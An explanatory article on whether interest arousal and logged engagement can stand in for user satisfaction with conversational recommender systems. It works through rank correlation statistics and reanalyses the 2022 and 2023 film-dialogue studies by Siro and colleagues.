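# Interest arousal and user satisfaction with conversational systems: what the correlations show and whether engagement can serve as a proxy

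## What do interest arousal, satisfaction and engagement mean here?

A conversational system is a computer program that people use by talking or writing to it in ordinary language, such as a voice assistant like Siri or Alexa, a customer-service chatbot or an AI assistant. To learn which conversations went well and why, researchers ask people to rate conversations and then look for the features, or aspects, that go together with high overall satisfaction. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2022) compared six aspects of conversations about films. Interest arousal, the extent to which the system tries to interest the user in a suggestion they do not know, had the highest correlation with overall satisfaction, narrowly ahead of task completion.

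If interest is correlated with satisfaction, developers might be able to track how engaged people are instead of asking them for ratings. Whether they can depends first on what researchers have measured as interest arousal, satisfaction and engagement.

### Systems for tasks and systems for talk

A task-oriented system helps someone do a particular thing, such as find a train or choose a film, while an open-domain system is meant for conversation on any subject. Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019), in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*, list dialogue length among the differences. A task-oriented dialogue should ideally meet the user's goal in as few exchanges as possible. Builders of open-domain systems mostly want to imitate social conversation, so they prefer long dialogues.

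The purpose of a system also determines how people judge it. An evaluator of a timetable service can write down the right answer in advance and count how often callers got it, but chat has no right answer. Liang and Li (2021), in *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, write that task success rates do not apply to chatbots because chatbots lack a specific goal. They add that automatic comparisons with a reference text agree only weakly with human judgement. Evaluators therefore have to ask people what the conversation was like.

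Film recommendation combines a task with chat. The user wants a film, but the recommender first has to learn their tastes, largely by chatting. Siro and colleagues therefore used aspects of both utility, meaning whether the system does its job, and the user's experience. Relevance and task completion come under utility, and understanding, efficiency, interestingness and interest arousal come under user experience.

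### Three ways to measure one conversation

A researcher can find out how a conversation went by asking the user, having an outsider read it, or looking at what the user did.

Suppose a woman asks a film assistant for something tense to watch tonight. She says she liked *Prisoners* but doesn't mention that she hopes for a film in English. The system suggests *Zodiac*, which she has seen, and then *The Vanishing*. She writes that she has never heard of it, and the system replies that it is a Dutch thriller from 1988 about a man who cannot stop looking for his missing girlfriend. She answers that it sounds good and closes the app.

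| Kind of measurement | What it might record here |
|---|---|
| The user's own rating | 3 out of 5 for the whole conversation |
| An annotator's rating | 5 out of 5 for the whole conversation, and the top mark for interest arousal, because the user accepted a film she did not know |
| Recorded behaviour | Four messages from the user, 90 seconds, next visit nine days later |

All of these entries are correct. The annotator doesn't know that the user dislikes subtitles. The log contains no opinion, and it would have been longer if the system had misread her first request and she had to repeat it.

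Amazon relied on users' own ratings in the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams built chatbots for social conversation. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018) reports that users ended each chat by giving one to five stars for how they felt about speaking with that chatbot again. For *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead had 40 annotators rate 6,800 dialogues between other parties, 1,000 of which were film recommendations. Siro's ratings also came from annotators. For a larger follow-up, *Understanding and Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Recommender Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2023) told annotators to judge each response by what the user wrote next, since they were not the users themselves.

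Deriu and colleagues describe a test by Schmitt and Ultes in which people using a bus information service rated it after every exchange and experts later rated the same dialogues. The two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66, where 1 would mean the same order throughout and 0 no relation. Experts agreed with one another only slightly better, at 0.72 on a different set of calls. Annotators thus recover much of the users' ordering, but not all of it. Users' own ratings are imperfect too, because users interpret the same question differently and forget details of the task an experimenter set them. Where rating is optional, the ratings probably also over-represent conversations that went well.

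### Satisfaction, interest and engagement

Overall satisfaction is a single rating of the whole dialogue, usually from 1 to 5. Some researchers, including Siro and colleagues, call it overall impression. Siro and colleagues cite Kelly's definition of satisfaction as the fulfilment of a user's desire or goal. However, the rating instructions vary between studies. Sun and colleagues told their annotators to give a 5 when the system met the request completely and efficiently, and a 4 when it met the request but took extra turns or gave more information than the user had asked for. An annotator who followed that rule strictly would take a point off the film assistant for its detour through *Zodiac*. The Alexa Prize star ratings instead measured users' wish for another conversation.

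Interest arousal measures how much the system tries to interest the user in accepting an unfamiliar suggestion. Siro and colleagues introduced it in 2022 and changed the wording somewhat in 2023. Despite the name, it mainly measures the system's attempt rather than the user's state of mind, which an annotator can only guess at from the text. It also requires a suggestion, so it has no obvious use in a chat about someone's day.

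Interestingness is a rating of how interesting a response or conversation is. Engagingness is a rating of how well it holds the user's attention and makes them want to continue. The paper on the evaluation tool *OpeNLGauge* (2025) defines the two separately in similar terms, but notes that they are closely related and that only some researchers treat them as distinct.

In practice, the terms overlap. Liang and Li collected 105 chatbot papers from six conferences between 2016 and 2020 and found more than 27 rating criteria. Eleven papers used engagingness and nine used interestingness. Liang and Li found that the definitions of both amounted to willingness to continue the dialogue. Dictionaries did not separate them either, since both words have to do with attracting attention. Liang and Li left both off their list of recommended criteria because, they argued, nobody can judge either quality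 from a single response.

The questions raters answer differ even more. Siro and colleagues counted a response as interesting when the system made chit-chat while presenting facts. In *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019), paid participants talked to chatbots and rated engagingness by saying how much they had enjoyed the conversation. Enjoying a chat is very close to being satisfied with it, so a high correlation between engagingness in that sense and overall satisfaction would follow almost by definition.

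Engagement is an even looser term. Shirvani, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Talking to an AI Mirror* that it has no universally accepted definition and that researchers commonly divide it into behavioural, cognitive and emotional parts. Engagement signals, such as the number of turns, time spent and return visits, capture only the behavioural part, but many developers use them to infer interest. Venkatesh and colleagues described engagement as a measure of interestingness and used the number of turns and the duration of a chat to indicate it. They conceded that a chatbot's misunderstandings can also lengthen a conversation, but judged the effect negligible after looking through a random sample. *Ericson* (2023), which describes an open-domain search agent, also treats the number of turns as the main indicator of users' interest. Siro and colleagues reject this practice for task-oriented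 systems, where a good dialogue is often short.

### PARADISE and the idea of predicting satisfaction

The best-known early attempt to compute satisfaction from other measurements is a framework from AT&T Labs, published in 1997. Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, assumed that two things make the user of a spoken dialogue system satisfied: success at the task, and a low cost of getting there. Costs include the number of utterances, the time taken and the number of repairs, which are utterances spent on clearing up a misunderstanding. They defined performance as follows:

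Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

Here κ stands for task success. To find it, the evaluator takes P(A), the share of details such as departure city and time that came through correctly, and corrects it for P(E), the share that chance alone would produce:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

With 79.5% of details correct and 7.9% expected by chance, κ is 0.777. Each cᵢ is one of the costs. N turns a quantity into a standard score by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which makes seconds and utterances comparable. To find the weights α and wᵢ, the evaluator collects satisfaction ratings for a set of dialogues and fits a regression that predicts the ratings from success and costs.

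Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for 16 users of two train timetable systems. Users of the first system succeeded more often, while users of the second needed fewer utterances and repairs. In the regression, task success had a weight of 0.40 and repairs 0.78, and together they explained 92% of the variance in satisfaction. The number of utterances dropped out of the formula, partly because it was strongly correlated with repairs. By these weights the second system did better despite its lower success rate, although with so few users the difference was only a trend (p < 0.07).

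Once evaluators have the weights, they can predict satisfaction without collecting more ratings. But the weights may not hold elsewhere, as Walker and colleagues themselves warned. Deriu and colleagues summarise the follow-up, which covered 544 dialogues between real users and three systems. The formula accounted for half of the variance in ratings on dialogues held back from the fitting. Weights fitted on an email system accounted for 55% of the variance on a train timetable system but 36% on a voice-dialling system. Weights fitted on novices accounted for only 4% among experienced users. According to the review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), evaluators now use PARADISE much less because more sophisticated chatbots are too complex for it.

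Walker and colleagues treated conversation length as a drawback and subtracted it in their formula, but two decades later Venkatesh and colleagues counted it as a sign of success.

### Why developers want a proxy

A proxy is a quantity that someone measures in place of the target, the quantity they care about, because it is more convenient. Satisfaction is inconvenient to measure. A user study takes careful preparation, and participants expect payment. Asking people while they use a product can be disruptive, as Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, and *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that frequent requests can lower satisfaction itself.

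Most people ignore rating buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), for example, explains the scarcity of ratings for a coding assistant by noting that programmers have little reason to interrupt their work to give one. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found only 65 clicks on "dislike" in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant, but 10,337 cases of users repeating a request. A company can log behaviour such as repeated requests for every user without asking them anything, but this behaviour is ambiguous. Hong and colleagues observe that someone who shares an answer may be pleased with it or may be about to complain.

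Rated interest arousal does not resolve this difficulty, because it is an annotator's judgement of what the system tried to do, whereas logged engagement is a count of what the user did. In the film conversation above, the rating is at its maximum although the count is small. Evidence about interest arousal therefore doesn't automatically apply to logged engagement, and even a proven correlation between them might not show that logged engagement tracks satisfaction. Suppose interest arousal has a correlation of 0.79 with satisfaction, as Siro and colleagues found in 2022, and a correlation of 0.5 with the number of turns, which is a made-up figure. The correlation between turns and satisfaction could then be anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.93.

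## How is a rank correlation computed and read?

A researcher can test whether interest arousal goes with satisfaction by taking a set of dialogues rated for both and computing a correlation coefficient, a number from −1 to 1. A positive value means that dialogues with higher interest arousal tend to have higher satisfaction, and a negative value means that they tend to have lower satisfaction. There are several such coefficients, and they can give quite different values for the same dialogues when the ratings have only three or five possible values.

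The ten dialogues below are invented. Their ratings use the scales that Siro and colleagues chose in 2022, which run from 1 to 3 for interest arousal and from 1 to 5 for overall satisfaction. The last four columns are used later.

| Dialogue | Interest arousal | Satisfaction | Rank, interest arousal | Rank, satisfaction | Difference d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
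| B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | −3 | 9 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| E | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7.5 | −2.5 | 6.25 |
| G | 3 | 3 | 8.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 12.25 |
| H | 3 | 4 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 1 | 1 |
| I | 3 | 5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | −1 | 1 |
| J | 3 | 5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | −1 | 1 |

### From Pearson's r to Spearman's ρ

The most widely used coefficient is Pearson's r. For each dialogue, the researcher subtracts the average interest arousal (2.1) from the dialogue's own, does the same for satisfaction (average 3.2), and multiplies the two differences. The product is positive if the dialogue is above average on both ratings or below average on both. Adding up the products and dividing by a term that keeps the result between −1 and 1 gives r:

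r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

For the ten dialogues, this is 7.8 / √(6.9 × 15.6), or 0.75. In a regression with a single predictor, the square of r equals R², the share of the variance that the regression accounts for. Interest arousal would account for 57% of the variance in satisfaction here.

Pearson's r measures how closely the points follow a straight line, so it depends on the distances between ratings. But satisfaction ratings are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no known distances. A 5 is better than a 4, and the step between them may differ in size from the step from 1 to 2. If a researcher scores the top rating as 10 instead of 5, the dialogues stay in the same order, yet r drops from 0.75 to 0.67. For this reason, Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025), in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*, treat r as undefined for ordinal variables. Many researchers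 still compute it for ratings, and Siro and colleagues reported it alongside the rank correlation.

Spearman's ρ solves the problem by discarding the distances. The researcher replaces each rating by its rank, from the lowest to the highest, and then applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. Dialogues with the same rating share the average of the places they occupy. Dialogues A, B and C, all with an interest arousal of 1, take up places 1 to 3 and so each have rank 2. The four dialogues with a 3 take up places 7 to 10 and have rank 8.5. The average rank is 5.5 on both sides, and the formula gives

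ρ = 57.25 / √(73.5 × 79) = 0.75

Here ρ and r agree to two decimals because satisfaction rises in fairly even steps. If the top rating were worth 10 points, or 100, ρ would still be 0.75. Ranks also limit the influence of a few extreme values, which helps little with five-point ratings but is useful for measures such as time spent, where one user may leave the app open overnight. However, in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010) recommend r when the data are complete and normally distributed, because no other estimate is then more precise in large samples.

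### Ties and Kendall's τ-b

Many textbooks give a shorter formula for ρ, which needs only the difference d between each dialogue's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

With n = 10 and Σd² = 38, the shortcut gives 1 − 228/990, or 0.77 instead of 0.75. It is exact only if no two dialogues share a rating, because the ranks are then 1 to 10 and each of the two sums of squares under the root is 82.5. Ties reduce these sums, here to 73.5 and 79, and the shortcut does not correct for this.

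An error of 0.02 is harmless, but the error grows with the number of ties. If the annotator had given all ten dialogues a 4 for satisfaction, the full formula would have no answer, because satisfaction would not vary and the formula would divide zero by zero. The shortcut would still give 0.55, which looks like a moderate correlation.

Kendall's τ-b takes a different route and compares dialogues two at a time. Ten dialogues form 45 pairs. A pair is concordant if the dialogue with the higher interest arousal also has the higher satisfaction, and discordant if it has the lower. Of the 45 pairs, 26 are concordant and only two are discordant: C and D, and F and G. The remaining 17 have a tie on at least one rating. Twelve pairs tie on interest arousal and six on satisfaction, and the pair I and J belongs to both counts. The formula subtracts the discordant pairs from the concordant ones and adjusts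 the denominator for ties on each side:

τ-b = (26 − 2) / √((45 − 12)(45 − 6)) = 24 / √(33 × 39) = 0.67

Related coefficients treat ties differently. Kendall's original τ divides 24 by all 45 pairs, which gives 0.53. Goodman and Kruskal's γ divides 24 by the 28 pairs without a tie, which gives 0.86. The rank correlation for the same ten dialogues can therefore be 0.53, 0.67, 0.75 or 0.86, depending on the coefficient, so a reader comparing two studies has to check that both used the same one.

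Ties also lower the highest value a coefficient can reach. Rearranging the satisfaction ratings in the table to match interest arousal as closely as possible would leave no discordant pairs, but ρ would reach only 0.96 and τ-b 0.92. γ would reach 1, which is why Pohle and colleagues prefer it to τ-b, although it ignores more than a third of the pairs here. The maximum is lower still for yes-or-no ratings. If they split the dialogues in half, their ρ with an untied ranking cannot exceed 0.87. Siro and colleagues rated efficiency yes or no and the other dialogue-level aspects on a three-point scale, which probably put efficiency at some disadvantage in the comparison.

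Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, report both ρ and τ for heavily tied ratings. They had an AI model score 65 emotional-support conversations and compared its scores with the 1-to-5 ratings participants gave at the time. Most ratings of supporters were 4 or 5.

| Participants' rating | ρ | τ | τ that would go with this ρ in normal data without ties |
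|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter's relevance, by the supporter | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Supporter's relevance, by the person seeking help | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Supporter's empathy, by the person seeking help | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Huang and colleagues explain that the 0.40 came from the shortcut formula and that full correction for ties leaves less than half of it. The drop from ρ to τ somewhat exaggerates the problem, because τ is normally smaller than ρ even without ties. A ρ of 0.40 would ordinarily go with a τ of about 0.27 (last column). The second row has the expected τ, but in the first row τ is little more than half the expected value, so ties probably did inflate the 0.40. Huang and colleagues put typical agreement between people on such ratings at 0.3 to 0.5. A correlation of 0.40 would therefore suggest that the AI model's ratings match a participant's about as well as another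 person's would, but the corrected value falls below that range.

### What a value means for two dialogues

A ρ of 0.79 does not mean that the proxy is right 79% of the time. A more practical way to read a correlation is to draw two dialogues at random, pick the one with the higher proxy, and ask how often it also has the higher target. The answer depends on how the values are distributed. Under a bivariate normal model, in which both quantities follow a bell curve and their scatter plot forms an ellipse, the chance is

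1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. The formula follows from the definition of τ as the chance that a pair is concordant minus the chance that it is discordant. In this model there are no ties, so the two chances add up to 1 and the chance of concordance is (1 + τ)/2. Xu and colleagues list the other step, a result known since the early twentieth century: the expected value of τ in normal data is (2/π) · arcsin(r). The r in the formula is Pearson's. To start from Spearman's ρ, one first converts it with r = 2 · sin(πρ/6), which makes little difference. The table includes the two values that researchers have reported for interest arousal in film dialogues, 0.79 and 0.62.

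| Correlation | Pearson's r in the model | Chance that the higher proxy goes with the higher target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| r = 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| ρ = 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| ρ = 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Perfect | 1 | 1.00 |

At a correlation of 0.11, the proxy is barely better than a coin toss for deciding which of two conversations went better. At 0.62 it is wrong more than one time in four, and at 0.79 one time in five.

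Real ratings have ties, which the model leaves out. In the ten invented dialogues, 26 of the 28 untied pairs, or 93%, are in the same order on both ratings. This is higher than the 78% that the model gives for a ρ of 0.75 because the coarse scales have turned many close pairs into ties, which this share excludes. If each of the 17 tied pairs counts as half right, the share falls to 77%.

These chances apply to dialogues paired at random, and many such pairs contain one clearly good dialogue and one clearly bad one. Two good dialogues are harder to tell apart. Choosing between two systems is a different problem, and even a strong correlation across dialogues can be misleading there.

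### How precise is the estimate?

A researcher who rated another 40 dialogues from the same system would get a somewhat different correlation. A 95% confidence interval shows how much it might vary. If many researchers each drew a sample and calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true correlation.

Correlations near 1 need special treatment. An estimate of 0.79 has plenty of room to be too high or too low, but the true value cannot exceed 1, so the errors are lopsided. Fisher's transformation stretches the scale to remove the limit:

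z = ½ · ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

On the new scale, the estimate is roughly normally distributed with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of independent dialogues. For the unrounded correlation of 0.7903 and 40 dialogues, z is 1.072 and the standard error is 0.164. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives 0.750 and 1.394, which convert back to correlations of 0.64 and 0.88. The same steps give an interval from 0.53 to 0.70 for a correlation of 0.62 with 200 dialogues, which overlaps slightly with the first, from 0.64 to 0.70. By the pairwise formula, a proxy with a correlation in the first interval orders between 73% and 85% of pairs correctly.

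The dialogues have to be independent. Five annotators who rate the same conversation all react to the same film suggestions, so their ratings do not count as five conversations. If a researcher with 40 dialogues and five ratings of each entered n = 200, the resulting interval of 0.73 to 0.84 would be far too narrow.

Even with the right n, these intervals are approximate because they use the standard error for Pearson's r. A common adjustment for ranks, by Bonett and Wright, multiplies the squared standard error by 1 + ρ²/2 and widens the first interval to about 0.61 to 0.89. Pohle and colleagues point out that approximations of this kind were shown to be inaccurate as early as 2002, and that ties also change the variance.

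 Their own method estimates the variance from the ratings themselves, ties included, and they have released it as software.

### What a p-value leaves open

Most papers report a p-value next to each correlation. It is the probability of getting a correlation at least this far from zero if the true correlation were zero. A small p-value is evidence that the two ratings are related, but it does not measure how strongly.

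The larger the sample, the weaker a correlation can be and still be statistically significant. With 40 dialogues, any correlation above about 0.40 has a p-value below 0.01. The threshold falls to 0.18 with 200 dialogues and to 0.026 with 10,000, which a company can easily log in a day. A proxy with a correlation of 0.026 would put 51% of pairs in the right order.

P-values do not show which of two aspects has the stronger relation to satisfaction. Siro and colleagues found p < 0.01 for every aspect they tested. Even when one correlation is significant and another is not, García-Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, shows that this is little evidence that the two differ. With 120 observations and a threshold of 0.05, a correlation of 0.180 is significant and one of 0.179 is not.

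When one correlation is significant and another is not, the two may or may not differ significantly, so the difference needs its own test. García-Pérez reanalysed a study of 73 programming students that related their grades to the ratio between the lengths of two fingers. The correlation was significant for the right hand (−0.22) but not for the left (−0.13). A direct test of the difference gave p = 0.46, so there was no good reason to think that the hands differed. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *cocor*, use invented data on 291 people in which an intelligence score has a correlation of 0.10 with general knowledge and 0.32 with logic. Again only the larger correlation is significant at the 0.05 level, but the direct test gives p = 0.006, which is evidence that the two correlations differ.

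### Testing whether two correlations differ

Interest arousal and task completion share a target, since the researcher correlates both with the same satisfaction ratings. If the sample happens to contain a few odd satisfaction ratings, both correlations move. A test for two separate groups of dialogues would ignore this, and so would a glance at whether two confidence intervals overlap. The Williams test takes it into account by including r₁₂, the correlation between the two aspects themselves:

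t = (r₁ − r₂) · √[(n − 3)(1 + r₁₂) / (2R + r̄²(1 − r₁₂)³(n − 3)/(n − 1))]

R = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂

Here r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the two aspects with satisfaction, and r̄ is their average. The researcher compares the result with a t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom. For 40 dialogues, a difference is significant at the 0.05 level if t is above 2.03 or below −2.03.

In the 2022 film study, the ρ with satisfaction was 0.7903 for interest arousal and 0.7895 for task completion. Assuming the two aspects correlate at 0.8 with each other, t for the difference is 0.01, and it stays at or below 0.03 for any assumed value from 0.5 to 0.95. The Pearson correlations, 0.834 and 0.828, are slightly further apart and give a t of 0.12 under the same assumption of 0.8. The data therefore provide no evidence that interest arousal is more closely related to satisfaction than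 task completion is. The difference would be significant only if the ρ for task completion were about 0.66 or lower.

Steiger's test makes the same comparison on Fisher's scale. It divides the difference between the two transformed correlations by a standard error that again depends on r₁₂, and compares the result with a normal distribution. Diedenhofen and Musch offer both tests in free software that requires only the three correlations and the sample size. Papers that rank aspects should therefore also report the correlations between the aspects so that readers can check the ranking. García-Pérez notes that papers rarely do this.

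García-Pérez compared ten such tests in simulations and recommended five, ranking Williams's first and Steiger's third. All five had nearly the same power to detect a real difference. When the data were not normally distributed, their false-alarm rates ranged from close to the intended 5% to several times that, depending on the shape of the distribution. Three-point ratings are not normally distributed, so a borderline result from either test is somewhat suspect. Alternatively, the researcher can draw dialogues at random from the sample, with replacement, until there are as many as before, then recompute both rank correlations. After repeating this a few thousand times, the researcher can count how often the aspect that came second in the original sample comes first.

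## What did the studies of interest arousal find?

Siro and colleagues based their 2022 results on 40 conversations about films, and in 2023 they extended the study to 200. Interest arousal again had the highest rank correlation with overall satisfaction, with task completion close behind, but every correlation was lower than before.

### How the annotators rated the dialogues

All the conversations in both studies come from ReDial, a public collection of 11,348 written dialogues in which one person asks for film recommendations and another makes them. The "system" was therefore a human, although annotators were told they were rating an intelligent system like Siri or Alexa.

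The annotators in 2022 were 32 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and five of them rated each dialogue. For each dialogue, an annotator first rated three of the recommender's responses for relevance and interestingness, seeing each response with the messages before it and the user's reply. On a second page, the annotator rated the whole dialogue for understanding, task completion, efficiency, interest arousal and overall impression, and explained the overall rating in a few words. Annotators could not return to the first page, so they could not change those ratings to match their verdict on the dialogue.

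The 2023 study by Siro and colleagues kept the original 40 dialogues and added 160, so it extends the first study and is not an independent replication. It had 70 annotators, 78% of whom had no experience with dialogue systems. The annotators also rated their satisfaction with each of the three responses from 1 to 5. At least three people rated each dialogue, and two more were added if there was no majority. To get one label per dialogue, Siro and colleagues dropped ratings more than 1.5 points from the mean and settled the remaining disagreements themselves.

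Annotators often disagreed. In 2022, a majority rated 26 of the 40 dialogues satisfactory (3 or more out of 5) and 6 unsatisfactory, while opinion on the other 8 was split. Fleiss' kappa for the overall rating was 0.41, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

### What the annotators had to look for

The definitions became more specific in 2023, when Siro and colleagues published the full instructions.

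| Aspect | Definition in 2022 | Requirement for the highest rating in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The response fits the previous message and the user's interest | The system recommends a film and the user says something positive about it |
| Interestingness | The system makes chit-chat while presenting facts | The system recommends a film while making small talk |
| Understanding | The system understands the user's request and fulfils it | The system understands the request and recommends films the user likes |
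| Task completion | The system makes suggestions that the user finally accepts | The system recommends films that the user likes and will watch |
| Efficiency | The system meets the user's interest within the first three exchanges | The same |
| Interest arousal | The system tries to interest the user in accepting an unfamiliar suggestion | The system encourages the user to accept an unfamiliar film, and the user agrees to watch it |

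In 2022, the options for interest arousal were "no", "somewhat" and "yes". The 2023 article describes interest arousal as a combination of novelty and explainability. The system suggests something new to the user and adds a brief explanation, such as the plot or the main actors, to persuade them. Annotators now chose from four options: 1 ("not applicable") if the user never said that a film was unknown to them, 2 if the system suggested an unknown film without encouraging the user to accept it, 3 if it encouraged the user without success, and 4 if the user agreed to watch the film.

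The new scale therefore measures the user's reply as well as the system's attempt. Two recommenders could describe the same film equally well but get a 3 and a 4 because their users replied differently. The position of "not applicable" on the scale is also odd. If Siro and colleagues used these numbers in their calculations, a recommender who found a film the user already knew of and wanted to see would score lower than one who named an unknown film and said nothing more about it. They don't explain in the article how they treated this option.

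One published dialogue shows how the rules work. A user asks for newer films and has no other preference. The recommender suggests *Thor: Ragnarok* and *Justice League*, then *Split*, none of which the user has seen, and finally *REC*, which it describes as a film about a zombie apocalypse. The user promises to watch them. All three annotators gave the last response the highest ratings for relevance, interestingness and satisfaction. Under the 2023 rules, the user's promise would also justify the highest rating for both task completion and interest arousal. Given this overlap, the correlation of 0.63 between these two aspects is unsurprising.

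### Correlations with overall satisfaction

The table gives both Spearman's ρ and Pearson's r between each aspect and overall satisfaction.

| Aspect | ρ, 2022 | ρ, 2023 | r, 2022 | r, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest arousal | 0.7903 | 0.6219 | 0.8341 | 0.6038 |
| Task completion | 0.7895 | 0.5987 | 0.8280 | 0.6429 |
| Understanding | 0.7589 | 0.4929 | 0.7928 | 0.5940 |
| Efficiency | 0.5946 | 0.3653 | 0.5697 | 0.4004 |
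| Relevance | 0.5199 | 0.3756 | 0.5622 | 0.3935 |
| Interestingness | 0.3374 | 0.1710 | 0.3603 | 0.2061 |

The aspects ranked in almost the same order by ρ across the studies, except that relevance moved slightly ahead of efficiency. But the correlations became much weaker. The drop in ρ ranged from 0.14 for relevance to 0.27 for understanding, and was 0.17 for interest arousal.

The 2023 figures include the original 40 dialogues, so the correlations in the 160 new ones were probably lower still. If the two sets had similar averages and spreads, ρ for interest arousal would have been about 0.58 in the new dialogues, compared with 0.79 in the original 40. With samples of this size, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between 2% and 5% of the time.

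Siro and colleagues do not explain the drop, but several things besides the sample changed. The 2023 study used new annotators and a new scale for interest arousal. The dialogues may have differed too, since annotators rated 46.5% as efficient in 2022 and 72.5% in 2023. The ratings may also have been combined differently. Each dialogue had a single label in 2023, but at least part of the 2022 analysis treated every annotator's rating separately, because 46.5% of 40 dialogues is not a whole number, while 46.5% of 200 individual ratings is 93. If the 2022 correlations were also calculated from separate ratings, annotators who were generous on every question would have pushed them up.

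Interestingness had the weakest correlation with satisfaction in both years. In 2023, relevance alone accounted for 37.7% of the variance in satisfaction ratings for single responses, and adding interestingness raised this to only 38.2%. Siro and colleagues suspect that annotators judge a response more harshly when asked directly whether it is interesting. The definition may matter more, because the 2023 instructions counted a response with no small talk as uninteresting even if it made the film sound fascinating, so the rating measures chattiness more than interest.

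### Interest arousal or task completion?

Siro and colleagues also fitted regressions that predict overall satisfaction from one or more aspects. The table gives the R² of each.

| Predictors | R², 2022 | R², 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Interest arousal | 0.696 | 0.365 |
| Task completion | 0.686 | 0.413 |
| Understanding | 0.629 | 0.353 |
| Efficiency | 0.325 | 0.160 |
| Relevance | 0.568 | 0.186 |
| Interestingness | 0.258 | 0.036 |
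| Relevance and task completion | 0.761 | 0.452 |
| All four dialogue-level aspects | 0.825 | 0.559 |
| All aspects | 0.844 | 0.607 |

The last figure for 2023 also includes satisfaction with the three responses.

In 2022, interest arousal was the best single predictor by a small margin. The 2023 article repeats this conclusion almost word for word, but it no longer fits the results. Task completion now had an R² of 0.413, compared with 0.365 for interest arousal, which was barely ahead of understanding. Pearson's r gives the same order, as it must with a single predictor. Only Spearman's ρ was still highest for interest arousal. In 2022, Siro and colleagues also wrote that a system's ability to interest the user in something new could determine the overall impression, but in 2023 they wrote this about completing the task instead.

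Neither aspect correlates significantly more strongly with satisfaction than the other. Given the correlation of 0.63 between them, the Williams test on the 2023 Pearson correlations gives t = 0.87, below the 1.97 needed for significance at the 0.05 level. The same test does show a significant difference between interest arousal and efficiency (t = 3.1). The data therefore support counting interest arousal among the aspects most closely related to satisfaction, but not ranking it first.

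Interest arousal's own contribution is also much smaller than its R² suggests, because it shares most of its information with the other aspects. Siro and colleagues report the correlations among the four dialogue-level aspects, so the effect of leaving one out can be calculated. R² would fall from 0.56 to about 0.52 without interest arousal, and to about 0.51 without task completion. The interest-arousal rating therefore adds only a little information about satisfaction for someone who already knows whether the user found a film, found it quickly and felt understood.

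Siro and colleagues conclude from the combined regressions that designers should attend to both utility and user experience. That is plausible, but an increase in R² is weak evidence for it, since adding a predictor can never lower R² in the data used for the fit. In 2023 they also counted satisfaction with single responses as part of user experience, so the user-experience regression had five predictors, including a satisfaction rating, while the utility regression had two. Their R² values, 0.572 for user experience and 0.452 for utility, are therefore not fairly comparable.

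### Recognising good and bad dialogues

In the 2023 study, Siro and colleagues also trained models to classify dialogues as satisfactory, which now meant a rating above 3, or dissatisfactory. Satisfactory dialogues were about three times as common, so the dissatisfactory ones were harder to find. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, performed best. Using all the aspects and the satisfaction ratings of the three responses, it found 67% of the dissatisfactory dialogues with no false alarms. A model that used only the three responses' satisfaction ratings found 56%, also with no false alarms.

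This improvement may amount to a single dialogue. All the detection rates for dissatisfactory dialogues in this comparison are multiples of one ninth (0.44, 0.56, 0.67 and 0.78), which suggests that the test set contained only nine such dialogues. The models would not save much work either, because a person still has to rate the aspects before a model can predict anything.

Siro and colleagues then examined which of 13 ratings the random forest relied on most. For satisfactory dialogues, interest arousal ranked first, with an importance of 16%, followed by satisfaction with the third response at 11%. For dissatisfactory dialogues, satisfaction with the second response ranked first, followed by the relevance of that response, and interest arousal ranked only ninth. Task completion ranked fourth for both. Siro and colleagues don't explain how they calculated importance for each class, although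 a random forest with two classes normally produces one set of values for both.

If the difference is real, the 2023 scale may explain it. A dialogue gets the highest rating for interest arousal only if the user accepts an unfamiliar film, and few users who do so will be dissatisfied. A low rating is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the recommender made no effort or that the user was happy with a film they had already heard of. In 2022, before "not applicable" became the lowest point on the scale, every dialogue with the lowest interest arousal rating was unsatisfactory overall.

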